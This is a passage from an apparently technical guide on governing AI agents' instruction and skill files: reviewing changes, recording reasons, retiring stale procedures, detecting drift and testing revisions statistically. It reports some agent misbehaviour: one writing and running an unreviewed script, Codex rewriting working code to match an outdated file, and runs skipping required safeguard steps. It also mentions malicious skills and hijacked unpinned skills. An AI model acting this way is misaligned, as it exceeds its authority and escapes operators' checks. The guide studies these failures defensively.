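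An answer passed this test if it contained the command or file that the rule named, so the 41 points partly reflect models repeating what they had just read. In a more realistic test, four agents worked in copies of the repositories, and the new version raised the rate at which they took the required action by 16 to 36 points. The gain fell by about half on average when the agents had to decide whether to open the skill, which is how skills normally work.

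Deleting a line also affects compliance. In a smaller analysis, compliance fell by 58 points when an author deleted a rule to replace it, and by 12 points when the author deleted only a duplicate.

Reviewers should therefore look hardest at lines that add, remove or replace a command, a file or an identifier. That wouldn't have caught Anthropic's length limit, which included none of these and looked like a harmless note about style. Reading the diff helps catch unauthorised or obviously wrong edits, but subtle effects need testing. Reviewers also need to see the text the model will receive. In July, a reviewer at xAI who looked at the change might have seen only code. The harness should print the complete prompt before sending it, so that the reviewer can compare it with the last approved one.

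### A reason for each line

Willison quotes a line in which OpenAI's Codex instructs GPT-5.5 not to mention goblins, gremlins, raccoons and several other creatures unless they are clearly relevant. OpenAI presumably had a reason, but the line doesn't include it, so someone who finds the line two models later can't tell whether it is safe to delete.

Instructions for agents accumulate. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?*, followed 247,694 instructions through the histories of 1,867 repositories and found that the number in a file more than tripled over its life. Wholesale rewrites, in which a maintainer removes at least three-quarters of a file at once, accounted for 67.2% of the instructions that disappeared. Afterwards the files grew again, faster than before. Only 0.9% of instructions had a recorded reason, but files that contained reasons were 33% less likely to be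 rewritten this way.

Chakrabarti's explanation is that maintainers forget why they added a line and then don't dare remove it. He models the chance of deleting an instruction that is a commits old as

h(a) ≈ e<sup>−ba</sup> × s(a)

The first factor is the chance that someone can still recover the reason for an instruction, and s(a) is the chance that the instruction is unnecessary. The best fit for b is 0.222, so the chance of recovering the reason halves about every 3.1 commits (ln 2 / 0.222). Deletions soon become so rare that maintainers never remove 74.5% of instructions, except in wholesale rewrites. If they add A instructions per commit, the file grows by about 0.745 × A instructions per commit for as long as they keep editing it.

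Forgetting in the model is inferred from deletions, because nobody asked the maintainers what they remembered. Maintainers might instead delete bad instructions early and keep the good ones, but a model based on that idea fitted the data worse. The forgetting theory is also consistent with Hong and colleagues' finding that authors rarely remove smells from their skill files.

A maintainer could test old lines instead of remembering why they are there, but thorough testing is impractical. If two lines enforce the same requirement, removing either one alone has no effect, even though removing both does damage. Anthropic's line-by-line ablations could miss such a pair. To rule out these pairs, the maintainer would have to test every combination of lines, and a file with 39 instructions, the median in the study, has about 550 billion combinations.

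Chakrabarti tested recorded reasons by having a model repeatedly revise a prompt for tasks with hidden requirements, using only feedback on what had failed. After 51 rounds, prompts without comments were 211.3% larger than the reference instructions. When the model could attach a comment to each line, recording the failure behind it and what had happened since, prompts were only 1.4% larger. The model doing the tasks never saw the comments. Both kinds of prompt met only 44.0% of the hidden requirements, so the comments kept the prompts short but did not improve their performance. In a small test on 11 real files, however, agents followed 44.2% of the relevant instructions after pruning with comments, compared with 37.6% after pruning without them.

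A comment on step 3 of the restore procedure might look like this:

```markdown
3. Take a snapshot of the present state.
   <!-- Makes step 5 reversible if someone picks the wrong
        backup. Keep it even if no restore has ever needed it. -->
```

The agent will also read such comments unless the harness strips them out, which may be useful when the reason is as short as this one. The second sentence is for whoever tidies the file next, since a snapshot that nobody has used looks like an obvious thing to cut. Chakrabarti recommends keeping a person involved in deletions and excluding safety-relevant instructions from automatic pruning.

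A commit message can also record the reason for a change, but many leave it out. *Prompting in the Wild* (2024) gives "Update prompts" and "Tweak prompts" as examples of messages that explain almost nothing. Only 0.4% of the subject lines in the commits that Wang and colleagues collected named a model version, so the commit history is little help to a team that changes models and needs to find the lines written for the old one.

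### Release, rollback and model-specific lines

In a gradual release, the team gives the new text to a small share of runs first and compares them with the rest. Changes need enough time between them for the comparison to work. Anthropic struggled to separate three problems that overlapped. Wang and colleagues found a median of less than three days between versions of public skills, which leaves little time to wait between changes.

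A team that restores a database twice a year has too few runs to test a new version on a tenth of them, since that would be one restore every five years. It would do better to try the new version on a test database and then have an engineer watch the first real run.

Rollback means returning to the last approved version, including the scripts and settings that went with it. If the team restores the old skill file but keeps the new `restore.sh`, it has a combination that nobody has tested. Rollback doesn't affect agents that have already opened the skill, because the faulty text is still in their context. The team has to stop or restart their runs.

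A line written for one model should reach only that model. Claude Code now has separate prompts for different models, so a length limit written for Opus 4.7 would not reach Opus 4.6. This is harder to do in skills, because Zhang and colleagues treat a hard-coded model name as a defect that makes a skill less portable. The team can keep the skill general and put the model-specific lines in the harness's settings, each with a model name and a condition for removal. For example, Claude Opus 5's system prompt has a paragraph about a temporary suspension of two other Claude models, which explains that the events happened after the model's training data ended. The condition for removing it might be the release of a successor trained on later data, which probably won't need the paragraph.

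### Withdrawing old copies

Nuclear plants and airlines treat procedures as controlled documents. American nuclear regulations require authorised people to review and approve each procedure and each change before release, and require staff to have and use the approved version where they work. The organisation that approved the original normally has to approve the change too. American airline manuals must show the date of the last revision on each affected page, and everyone who holds a manual has to keep it up to date. Organisations that work this way commonly number the official copies so they can collect or mark the old ones when a revision comes out.

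Of these controls, xAI most clearly lacked the last in July. Its retired instructions were like an old binder left on a shelf in the control room. Agents may be worse than people at noticing this kind of mistake. An operator who has used the new procedure for a month might wonder why the old one looks different, but an agent with no memory of earlier runs has nothing to compare it with.

In other ways, withdrawal is easier with agents. A harness can fetch the approved skill from one place at the start of every run, so nobody has to replace paper copies by hand. The team still has to look for copies elsewhere, such as on engineers' laptops, in the agent's saved notes, and in programs compiled from an earlier version of the text. The team should delete a retired procedure from everything an agent can search and keep it only in the version history, because an agent might follow the text even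 if it is labelled "deprecated".

Full document control is slow and would be excessive for a skill that formats commit messages. It makes sense for the restore procedure, which changes rarely and can destroy data.

### Skills from outside sources

A skill from a public marketplace brings in instructions, and sometimes scripts, from someone the team has never met. Shenao Wang and colleagues, cited by Zhang and colleagues, examined 150,108 skills from seven registries and identified 620 malicious ones, or roughly one in 240. A company that installs hundreds of skills without checking them could easily end up with a malicious one. Carelessness seems much more common than malice. *Towards an Agent Operating System* gives a figure of 26% for skills that contain at least one security vulnerability.

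Before installing a skill, the team should check its provenance, meaning who wrote it, what they based it on, and whether anyone still maintains it. *SoK* recommends that authors sign their skills cryptographically so that users can verify the author and detect tampering. A signature doesn't show that the instructions are good, so someone who knows the task still has to read them and any scripts.

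*SoK* also recommends pinning, which means installing a specific version instead of always taking the latest. Without pinning, an attacker who takes over a popular skill can send new instructions to every agent that uses it. Pinning also delays corrections and security fixes, so when a new version comes out, the team member who owns the skill should read what changed and approve it like any other change.

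## Keeping the text accurate as systems change

Requiring approval for every edit keeps bad changes out of a procedure, but it doesn't help when the system changes and nobody proposes an edit.

### How a correct line goes out of date

The instruction "Use print() for progress messages" is worded as a command, but it also records how a project's code looked when someone wrote the line, as Xu and Wu (2026) point out in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*. If the team later switches to a logging library, the record becomes false, but nothing in the wording shows that it is out of date.

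Whoever changes the code may not know that an instruction file refers to it. Xu and Wu traced cases in large, active projects. After Supabase moved its dashboard to React 19, a skill file still described it as React 18 for 13 days and instructed agents to avoid the newer patterns. In OpenAI's Codex repository, someone deleted a document, but for another 24 days an instruction file still required agents to update it.

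Treude and Baltes, cited in *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026), ran a checker on 356 public repositories and found outdated references in the agent instructions of 23.0%. The true share of repositories with outdated instructions is probably higher, because the checker looks for references to code that no longer exists and would miss the line about print.

Studies disagree about how often people revise these files. Xu and Wu cite a finding that 73.8% of AI configuration files in company repositories had not changed since the first commit. But *Agent READMEs* (2025) reports that 67.0% of Claude Code's instruction files had been changed in more than one commit. The samples differ, and neither figure measures accuracy, because an author can add a line to a file every week without rereading the old ones.

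A new software release can make a lot of text wrong at once. *Repo2Skill-Evo* (2026) covers 105 releases from 57 code repositories, each with a set of skills that an expert had checked against the previous version. Every release made some skill text obsolete, and the median was 92 lines. These were selected releases, so a minor bug fix may well not affect a skill.

A stale skill gives no warning, because it still loads and its description still matches the same requests. If a team restores a database twice a year and the backup format changes the day after a restore, the error in step 6 could go unnoticed for six months. The person who finds it will be in the middle of an emergency and may report a failed command instead of an outdated page, as some of Microsoft's engineers probably did.

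### The Texas City startup procedure

On 23 March 2005, operators at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, restarted a processing unit after maintenance. They pumped flammable liquid into a 170-foot tower for over three hours without letting any out. The tower overflowed, liquid shot out of a vent stack, and the resulting vapour cloud exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180.

According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), managers had not regularly updated the startup procedure as the unit's equipment, design and purpose changed. For example, the procedure did not reflect that the tower's relief valves now opened at about 40 pounds per square inch instead of 70. It also gave no method for handling the large swings in liquid level that happened during most startups and could damage the furnace.

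Operators had therefore worked out their own method. The procedure specified filling the tower to the middle of the level gauge's range, about 6.5 feet. Computer records covered 19 startups over five years, including the last one. In 15 of them, the liquid rose above the top of the gauge's range, about nine feet, so operators could not readily tell how much was in the tower. Only one startup kept both the level and the pressure within limits.

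Managers had access to these records but did not investigate any of the 18 earlier startups. Every year they certified the procedure as up to date and complete. A 2001 audit had already found that a number of the refinery's operating procedures were out of date and did not match practice. Managers could evidently certify the procedure without anyone comparing it with the unit or with the records of the last startup.

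The Board blamed the outdated procedure, but also tired operators, too few staff, faulty instruments and the placing of occupied trailers near the unit. The most important instruction, to send liquid from the tower to storage, was still correct, and BP said that following the procedures would have prevented the disaster. The Board replied that managers had taught operators to treat the procedures as outdated guidance. On this account, the outdated steps led to practice drift by making operators less likely to follow a correct one.

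The refinery's instrument data sheets were out of date too. They gave the wrong density for the liquid, which probably led technicians to miscalibrate the level gauge. The Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP* adds that nobody had updated the sheets since 1975, as far as the Board could tell. Sixteen minutes before the explosion, the gauge showed about eight feet and falling, while the true level was 158 feet. This case is the closer parallel to an agent running `restore.sh` exactly as written when the script still points to a retired server.

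### Agents follow the old text

The operators at Texas City had learned from experience not to rely on the procedure. An agent without memory of earlier runs can't learn this way, and Xu and Wu's experiment suggests that it will usually follow the outdated text even when it can see the conflict.

Researchers built 40 small Python projects in which the code used one convention and an outdated instruction file required another. Claude Code and Codex each added a feature to every project, and 90.1% of their choices matched the outdated file. Claude Code mostly followed the file but mentioned the conflict in its final reply in 79 of 80 runs. Codex mentioned it in only two of its 80 runs. In 20 of its runs, Codex rewrote working code to match the file, and in 17 of those the project's original tests then failed.

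Xu and Wu attribute this to the order of priority among instructions. The harness supplies the file as an instruction, while the code reaches the model as tool output, which ranks lower. To use the same order in the code's favor, they added a sentence to the user's own instruction file that gave existing code precedence and required the agent to report every inconsistency. The share of choices that matched the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%. Codex stopped rewriting old code, and both agents reported conflicts in every run.

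In every test project, however, it was the file that was out of date. If a team has just adopted a new convention and most of the code still follows the old one, the same sentence would make agents copy the old convention. It would also be dangerous in the restore procedure, where an agent that deferred to the system could skip step 6 when the new manifests contain no row counts. Xu and Wu distinguish rules, such as running the tests before a commit, from descriptions of the code, and their sentence suits only descriptions. When a safeguard doesn't match the system, the agent should stop and report the problem, as the rewritten step 6 requires. The instruction to report inconsistencies is useful in either case.

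Outdated text remains a risk even when a person carries out the AI's advice. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Amazon's shopping website had four serious incidents in one week in early March 2026, including one that kept customers from checking out for six hours. Amazon confirmed that in one of the incidents, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki.

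Amazon denies that AI caused the incident. It blames a user error that its systems allowed to have too broad an effect, and says no incident involved AI-written code. Roytburg, citing the Financial Times, reports that an internal document had listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents until someone deleted the reference. Amazon hasn't identified the incident that involved the wiki, so outsiders can't link the page to the six-hour failure.

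The public facts are too few to show how much the wiki mattered. Still, someone who opens an old page can see its date or a reference to a retired system, but an AI tool's summary may leave these out. A tool that gives advice from a procedure should also give the date when someone last checked the procedure.

The same problem affects an agent's own notes. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) warns that an old memory can override what an agent has just observed, because nothing marks the memory as expired.

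### Checking what a procedure assumes

To find stale lines before anyone relies on them, a team could test every web address, version number and file path in a skill, but this raises many false alarms. An old version number in a comment is harmless, while the same number in an installation command may stop the procedure from working.

SkillGuard, which Fan, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation*, introduced, tries to tell these cases apart before it checks anything. It has four steps:

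1. **Extract.** Fixed patterns find explicit mentions of the outside world, such as web addresses, version numbers and environment variables. A language model adds assumptions that are hard to find by pattern, such as the expected format of a response.
2. **Sort.** The model labels each mention "operational" if the procedure depends on it and "incidental" if it does not. Each record has the form c = (t, r, v, e), where t is the type of assumption, r its role, v the value to check and e the passage it came from. Most skills produce 15 to 40 records.
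3. **Check.** SkillGuard ignores the incidental records. It compares the others with a list of known changes or, if there is no list, with live sources such as software registries.
4. **Repair.** A model receives the skill, the failed record, the passage, and the old and new values where these are known. It writes two candidate repairs, and SkillGuard accepts the first that contains the new value and no longer contains the old one.

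To test SkillGuard, Fan and colleagues built DriftBench, which pairs skills with 281 changes that break them and 599 controls that should raise no alarm. In 250 of the controls, a value had changed but the procedure didn't depend on it. SkillGuard raised no false alarms on the controls, which suggests a true rate below about 0.6% for cases like these. A checker that tested every value, whether or not the procedure depended on it, had a false alarm rate of 40%.

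SkillGuard missed more changes than the headline figures suggest. It found 76% of them (32 of 42) with the best of five models, and between 24% and 62% with the others. With so few changes in the test, the true rate for the best model could easily be ten points higher or lower.

Repair depended heavily on information about what was wrong. The model succeeded in 2 of 20 cases (10%) when it was told only that the skill was stale, and in 25 of 32 (78%) when it was told which assumption had failed. With a plain description of the change, it succeeded in 12 of 20 (60%), and the difference between that and SkillGuard's 78% could be chance. SkillGuard found and repaired 25 of the 42 changes in the breakdown (about 60%).

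Fan and colleagues also ran SkillGuard on 49 real skills, after recording which were stale. It flagged 12 of the 22 stale skills and two that they had labelled current, which reviewers later decided were also stale. One of those two had a documentation link that now redirected, a kind of change that the paper elsewhere calls possibly harmless. The line between operational and incidental is evidently less clear than a score of zero false alarms implies.

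The method works best when one value replaces another. It found all the changed web addresses and version numbers in the breakdown, but it did poorly when a whole way of working had changed. Of three changes to how users log in, it found two and repaired none. It also needs something to check against. A company's internal servers don't appear in any public registry, so a team would have to write those checks itself.

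### Three lines of the restore procedure

Applied to three lines of the restore file, the method gives the following results.

| Line | Role | Check |
|---|---|---|
| `version: "1.0"` | Incidental, since no step uses it | None |
| Step 5: "Run the restore script, `scripts/restore.sh`" | Operational | The script exists, and the server it names is on the current list of live servers |
| Step 6: "Compare row counts with the backup's manifest" | Operational | The newest manifest has a row count for every table |

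A pattern search would easily find the version number and the path to the script. It would miss the server, whose name appears in the script but not in the skill file, so the database team should add that check by hand. Step 6 contains no path or number, so only a human or model that understands the sentence would notice that it relies on an assumption about the manifest's contents. SkillGuard found three of the five changes of this kind in the breakdown and repaired two.

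When the new backup format arrives, the check on step 6 will fail. The easiest repair is to delete the comparison, which would make the text accurate but remove a safeguard. The procedure's owner has to decide whether to put the counts back in the manifest or get them from somewhere else.

Until then, it would be better for the harness to load the skill with a warning on step 6 and keep the limit that blocks the traffic switch in step 7. Not loading the skill at all would leave an engineer with no procedure in an emergency.

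*Codified Context* (2026) describes a simpler warning of this kind. At the start of each session, a script checks which parts of the code have changed recently and warns the agent if nobody has updated the matching documents. The script needs no model, but it can't distinguish important changes from trivial ones. A marketplace in *Internal APIs Are All You Need* (2026) goes further by testing the web services behind its skills every six hours and removing a skill from search results once a failure is confirmed. *SoK* describes such checks as largely absent from the systems that existed in early 2026.

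### Letting agents revise the text

Finding a stale line is only useful if someone then corrects it. *Repo2Skill-Evo* tested whether agents can do this when they already have the complete list of code changes in a release. Its score combines two goals, changing the stale lines and leaving the others alone:

F<sub>1</sub> = 2 × (stale lines changed) / (all stale lines + all lines changed)

If a skill set has 92 stale lines and an agent changes 100 lines, 60 of them stale, it scores 2 × 60 / (92 + 100), or 62.5%. The six frontier models tested averaged between 29.9% and 69.7%. Some runs missed whole files that needed changes, while others edited too widely. Although the score counts harmless rewording as an error, even the best agent's revisions would need a careful reviewer.

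Incidents are another source of corrections, since they show what an engineer had to do. D'Antonio and Xie (2025), in *Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation*, studied this with a team of eight engineers at Amazon Web Services, over 17 weeks and 232 incident tickets. In the first eight weeks, an agent read the runbooks and commented on each new ticket. In the next nine, a second agent also compared the first agent's comment with what had resolved the ticket and proposed edits to the runbooks, and engineers decided which edits to make.

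Judging by D'Antonio and Xie's figures, repairs did not get faster after the agent started proposing edits. The average repair time for automated alarms was 4.2 days in the first phase and 4.7 in the second, and the average for customer tickets rose from 7.8 to 9.6 days. D'Antonio and Xie describe a downward trend, and the mean for automated alarms did fall during the first phase, from 12.9 days in week 3 to less than a day in week 8, but it had been only 2.7 days in week 1.

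The runbooks grew by a third, from 61,392 words to 81,858. Their TF-IDF score, which the study used to measure specificity, fell slightly, from 0.579 to 0.569. A word scores high if it is common in one document and rare in the others. D'Antonio and Xie doubt that TF-IDF measures usefulness here. In one week, the word "data" scored about 50, while the name of a database column, a far more specific term, scored less than 0.01.

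The number of edits is also discouraging. The text of the study mentions 28, but its weekly tables show 28 in the first phase and another 21 in the second. The rate fell from about 36 edits per 100 tickets to about 14, even though the agent was supposed to encourage edits in the second phase. The engineers may already have filled the obvious gaps, or the larger number of tickets may have left them less time to write.

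D'Antonio and Xie draw no firm conclusion from their measurements, though they are optimistic about the system and the engineers wanted to keep it. They had no comparison group, and many things outside the runbooks affect how long a ticket stays open. One incident could also create several tickets, and the agent's tools changed during the study. The agent used Claude Sonnet 3.7, which is now well behind the best models, so a current agent might propose better edits.

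A more basic problem is that the agent looked only for missing text, not obsolete text, so a runbook can grow by a third and still keep every stale line. The agent also once proposed checking a log file that did not exist, but a reviewer caught the mistake. D'Antonio and Xie advise against letting such an agent read its own earlier feedback, because that feedback can lead it to settle on a wrong answer.

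### When to review

A team can review a procedure on a fixed date, whenever someone uses it, or when one of its assumptions fails.

| Trigger | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| A date, such as every quarter | Anything a careful reader can notice, including steps that no longer serve a purpose | Changes between reviews, and everything if the reader only signs |
| Use, in an incident or a drill | Steps that fail in practice, and gaps in the text | Branches that nobody took, and procedures that nobody used |
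| A failed assumption | Changes to a known dependency, often within hours | Assumptions that nobody recorded, and bad advice that still runs |

*Ensuring Runbooks are Up-to-Date*, published by Gremlin, which sells reliability testing, recommends reviewing runbooks quarterly, or monthly if they go out of date sooner. If changes happen at random times, a quarterly review finds them after about six and a half weeks on average, and an annual review after six months. Supabase's skill file was stale for 13 days, so a quarterly review would probably have missed the problem.

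Gremlin also suggests making runbook updates part of the checklist for each software release, and letting a new team member lead a drill from the runbook while experienced colleagues watch. Newcomers notice gaps that the others fill from memory. An agent can also expose these gaps because it lacks the team's unwritten knowledge, but it may make a plausible guess where a newcomer would ask.

Failed assumptions should be the main trigger for reviewing the restore procedure. The checks on the script and the manifest are light enough to run every night, whether or not anyone needs a restore. A new version of the backup software or a new model should also prompt a review, because instructions that suited the old model may limit the new one. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends giving each standing instruction its own review trigger and a condition for deleting it, making it easier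 to see which lines to reread after each kind of change.

Two restores a year are too few to keep the procedure accurate through use alone, so the team should also run drills on a test database. A yearly reading by the owner is still worthwhile for reviewing what can't be checked automatically, such as whether the on-call engineer is still the right person to approve a restore. For a skill that formats commit messages, correcting mistakes as people notice them is probably enough.

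Gremlin advises putting two dates on every runbook, one for the last update and one for the last validation. An engineer who corrects a spelling mistake in the restore file should change only the update date. The validation date should change only after someone has run the procedure, and it should link to the record of that run, evidence that was missing each year when BP's managers renewed their certificate.

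## Testing a procedure before release

A new or newly revised procedure has never been run, so its first run should be on a test system. Operations teams rehearsed their runbooks this way long before they had agents.

### Rehearsing with people

The simplest rehearsal is a walkthrough, in which someone who didn't write the runbook follows it on a test system while the author watches silently. Each question the reader has to ask reveals a gap in the runbook. AWS recommends a run like this before anyone relies on a runbook.

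Rehearsing an incident adds uncertainty to a test. Google's engineers play a game called the Wheel of Misfortune, in which one of them responds to an imaginary outage and a colleague describes what the monitoring would show after each action. In *Incident Management Guide*, Crume, Cepoi and colleagues recommend regular practice of this kind, partly because it lets less experienced staff learn safely. They add that playbooks help only if the people on call know they exist.

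The responder in this game only describes the commands, so players won't discover that a script has disappeared. They can discover this through fault injection, in which somebody breaks a system on purpose and others have to repair it. Google does this on a large scale in its DiRT (disaster recovery testing) exercises. To test the restore procedure, a team could drop a table from a test database, damage one of the backups and ask an engineer to recover the data.

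Drills take up people's time, and anyone who has seen a fault once will recognise it the next time. An agent without memory can be tested on the same fault hundreds of times, and it needs repeated tests because it may act differently on each run.

An agent may also improvise where a person would ask. *No Attack Required* (2026) describes a security-audit skill that told the agent to run a script immediately, without asking for consent. The script didn't come with the skill, so the agent wrote a 6-kilobyte script and ran it without review. A language model that only read the skill files often missed defects like this, so testing needs to include running the skill.

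### Whether the skill loads

The first test is whether the right requests load the skill. The author needs one list of requests that should load it and another of requests that should not. For `restore-database`, they might include:

| Should load | Should stay out |
|---|---|
| "Someone dropped the customers table. Put it back." | "The auditors need a copy of last Tuesday's customer data." |
| "Return the orders database to 14:00 yesterday." | "Did last night's database backup finish?" |
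| "The migration corrupted billing. Go back to before it ran." | "Restore the old logo on the website." |

The second list should contain near misses, requests that resemble the skill's task but shouldn't load it, because almost any description will keep the skill from loading when someone asks for a poem. The current description may well load the skill for the auditors' request. After narrowing it, the author should run both lists again to check that the skill still loads for a genuine restore. Anthropic advises authors to watch whether a skill activates when expected, but its guide includes no test for skills that load when they shouldn't.

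The agent should have the team's other skills installed during this test, since choosing from one skill is much easier than choosing from a hundred. slowdini's *eval-magic*, a command-line program for testing skills, stages a skill alone by default but has an option to include other skills.

The program also reports how often the agent used the skill. According to its documentation, a run without the skill is no evidence about the skill's quality. Ignoring those runs makes sense when judging the skill's steps, but not when judging the results users get. If a skill raises the success rate from 60% to 90% but loads in only half the runs, users get a success rate of about 75%. A team should look at both the success rate when the skill loads and the rate across all runs.

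### With the procedure, without it, and with the old one

The next test compares paired runs with and without the procedure. For each test case, eval-magic starts two fresh sessions in separate copies of the same files, one with the skill and one without, and grades both the same way. To grade a run, it can search the trace for a tool call, run a command on the finished files, check the size of the change against a limit, or ask a model to judge. It adds any hidden tests only after the agent has finished, so the agent can't tailor its work to them.

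A revised skill can work better than no skill and still be worse than the version it replaces, so the useful comparison is with the old version. The team should run both versions over the same period with the same model and harness. Otherwise a vendor update could explain the difference in results.

The grader should inspect the state the agent leaves behind as well as its final message. In an example from Microsoft, an agent confirmed a special request on a booking, but the special-requests field was still empty.

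A grader can't detect a skipped safeguard from the final state alone, so it also needs the trace. In *One Step at a Time*, Schabert and Peters (2026) ran four open-weight models on business procedures and recorded which tools each run called. In a procedure for checking a business's identity, 31% to 49% of each model's correct answers came from runs that called fewer than half of the expected tools. A test that scored only answers would have counted all of these runs as successes.

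The team has to define compliance before it runs the test. When Schabert and Peters gave the agent one step at a time instead of the whole procedure, the share of GLM 5's runs that called at least half of the expected tools rose from 92% to 99%. But the share that called all of them fell from 87% to 84%, so whether the change helped depends on the pass mark. For the restore, a pass mark of half the steps would be far too low, and the order of the steps also matters.

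### Removing one line at a time

If the new version does worse, ablation can help find the line responsible. The team makes copies of the file, each with one line removed, and runs them on the same cases as the full version. One set of runs of the full version can serve as the comparison for every copy.

Testing a 20-line procedure by removing one line at a time, with 350 runs for each copy, takes 7,000 runs, plus 350 for the full text. The team can use fewer runs by removing whole steps first and going line by line only where the score changes. Testing 20 useless lines at the 5% level will produce about one false alarm on average, so the team should repeat the test for any line that seems to matter. It should also try removing duplicate rules together.

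An ablation measures a step's effect only in the situations the test cases cover. Testing the snapshot step in the restore procedure requires a case in which the ticket names the wrong time and someone asks the agent to undo the restore. Without such a case, seeing no change in results when the step is removed is not a reason to delete it.

### How many runs a test needs

Small drops in quality are expensive to detect. If p<sub>1</sub> is the old version's true pass rate and p<sub>2</sub> the new one's, each version needs about

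n = (1.96 + 0.84)<sup>2</sup> × [p<sub>1</sub>(1 − p<sub>1</sub>) + p<sub>2</sub>(1 − p<sub>2</sub>)] / (p<sub>1</sub> − p<sub>2</sub>)<sup>2</sup>

independent runs. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, meaning that two equally good versions will appear to differ in 5% of tests. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so the test will detect a real drop of this size four times out of five. The square brackets contain the random variation in the results, and the last term is the square of the drop.

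For a fall from 70% to 67%:

n = 7.84 × (0.21 + 0.2211) / 0.0009 ≈ 3,750

For a fall from 70% to 60%:

n = 7.84 × (0.21 + 0.24) / 0.01 ≈ 350

Detecting a drop about a third as large therefore takes more than ten times as many runs. Anthropic's first tests of its length limit for Claude Code missed a drop similar in size to the smaller one.

Whether 7,500 runs is too many depends on the task. In Schabert and Peters's tests, where the tools returned prepared answers, each Kimi K2.5 run cost about two cents, so the whole comparison would cost about $160. At $5 a run, it would cost $37,500, and few teams would spend that to test a change to one sentence.

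Many skill tests are far smaller. The example results in slowdini's documentation have pass rates of 83% with a skill and 33% without it, from six runs each. If each run either passed or failed, that is five passes against two. A skill with no effect would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about 24% of the time.

A small test can also lead a team to approve a harmful change. Suppose a revision lowers the true pass rate from 70% to 60%, and the team tries each version 20 times. The worse version will match or beat the old one in about three tests out of ten, and the difference will be statistically significant in only about one out of ten. Even with 100 runs each, scores of 70% for the old version and 68% for the new one are compatible with anything from a 15-point loss to an 11-point gain, so a finding of "no significant difference" shows little more than that the test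 was too small.

When testing a safeguard, the team wants to know how often the agent skips it. An agent that skips the approval in one run out of ten will still complete three runs without a skip 73% of the time (0.9<sup>3</sup>). The minimum in Anthropic's checklist is three evaluations, which is enough to find gross faults but too few to find this one reliably. The team needs 29 runs without a skip to be 95% confident that the skip rate is below 10%, and about 300 to be equally confident that it is below 1%.

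### What pairing by task saves

The first formula assumes that the two sets of runs are independent. If both versions attempt the same tasks, much of the variation cancels out because each task's difficulty affects both versions. Only tasks on which their results differ help distinguish the versions.

Let b be the share of tasks that the old version passes and the new one fails, and c the share where the reverse happens. With one run per task for each version, the number of tasks needed is about

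n = (1.96 + 0.84)<sup>2</sup> × [b + c − (b − c)<sup>2</sup>] / (b − c)<sup>2</sup>

Suppose the pass rate falls from 70% to 67% because 6.5% of all tasks pass only with the old version and 3.5% pass only with the new one. The test then needs about 860 tasks instead of 3,750. If the two results on each task were unrelated, they would differ on about 43% of tasks instead of 10%, and the formula would give 3,750 again.

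A team can estimate how much pairing will help by running the old version twice on the same tasks. If the two runs give different results on 10% of the tasks, the old and new versions will probably differ on at least that many. Pairing therefore helps least when an agent's results vary a lot from run to run.

A team with only 50 tasks can run each one many times to measure quite precisely how a revision affects them. But repeating these tasks won't show how the revision affects kinds of requests that aren't in the set.

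### New models and SOP-Bench

The team should also repeat these tests on every model that will use the procedure, including any that the vendor presents as an upgrade. *SOP-Bench* (Nandi, Datta and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on more than 2,000 tasks governed by standard operating procedures (SOPs) from 12 fields, including patient registration, aircraft inspection and dangerous goods. Experts drafted the procedures, a model refined them and generated the tools and data, and experts checked the results. Some procedures deliberately include irrelevant details, ambiguous conditions or redundant tools.

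The team built two simple agents. The function-calling agent uses the model's built-in ability to call tools, while the ReAct agent alternates between written reasoning and tool calls. These are the average success rates for five of the Claude models:

| Model | ReAct | Function calling |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Opus | 72.4% | 68.2% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 69.4% | 66.4% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 68.3% | 66.7% |
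| Claude 4 Sonnet | 68.7% | 67.8% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 63.3% | 67.5% |

In the ReAct agent, performance fell from version 4 to version 4.5 by 4.1 points for Claude Opus and 5.4 for Claude Sonnet. Nandi and colleagues instead highlight the gap between Claude 4 Opus and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, which compares a larger model with a smaller one. Given the number of tasks, the drops within each line are probably real. In the function-calling agent, they shrink to 1.5 and 0.3 points, which could easily be noise. The upgrade seems to have hurt performance in only one harness, so a team has to test the model inside the harness it will use.

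The choice of tools also matters. On a video annotation procedure, Claude 4.5 Sonnet succeeded on 20.8% of tasks with 26 tools and on 37% when Nandi and colleagues removed the 20 it didn't need.

The newest model in that study dates from 2025. In October 2026, Schabert and Peters published newer results on SOP-Bench, from 15,475 runs on 13 of its procedures. They counted an answer as a success only if it was correct and the agent had called at least half of the expected tools. Given identical text, Ministral 3 8B, a small model, scored 61.0% and Kimi K2.5 scored 85.5%.

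Rewriting the procedures made nearly as much difference as changing the model. DeepSeek V3.2 gave correct answers on 61% of tasks with the original procedures and 83% with the rewritten ones, although about four of those 22 points came from runs that bypassed the procedure. The rewritten procedures named the exact tool and inputs for each step, gave thresholds for decisions and covered edge cases. Schabert and Peters had first tried only adding words such as MUST and SHOULD, which made a negligible difference.

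The benchmark also had a bug. In a procedure for inspecting warehouse packages, a tool decided whether a barcode matched by checking whether the order number was even. The tool's results differed from the answer key in 62 of 150 cases, so an agent that followed the procedure perfectly could score at most 58.7%. When DeepSeek had the whole procedure at once, it ignored the tool, read the barcode result from the input data, and scored 57%. When it received one step at a time, it followed the tool and scored 45%. Someone should therefore read the traces of failed runs before blaming the procedure.

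Neither study includes the strongest current models. Claude Fable 5 had the highest score in July 2026, 51%, on EnterpriseOps-Gym-AA, a related benchmark of work in business systems (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

### How MANTRA turns a manual into tests

Writing trace checks by hand is slow when the manual is long. Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026), in *MANTRA*, have a language model write them and then use a logic solver to look for mistakes. The process has five steps:

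1. MANTRA divides the manual into linked passages and picks a few of them. The model writes a request that those passages govern, with specific names and quantities.
2. The model writes checks on the trace. A check can require a tool call, forbid one or require two calls in a certain order.
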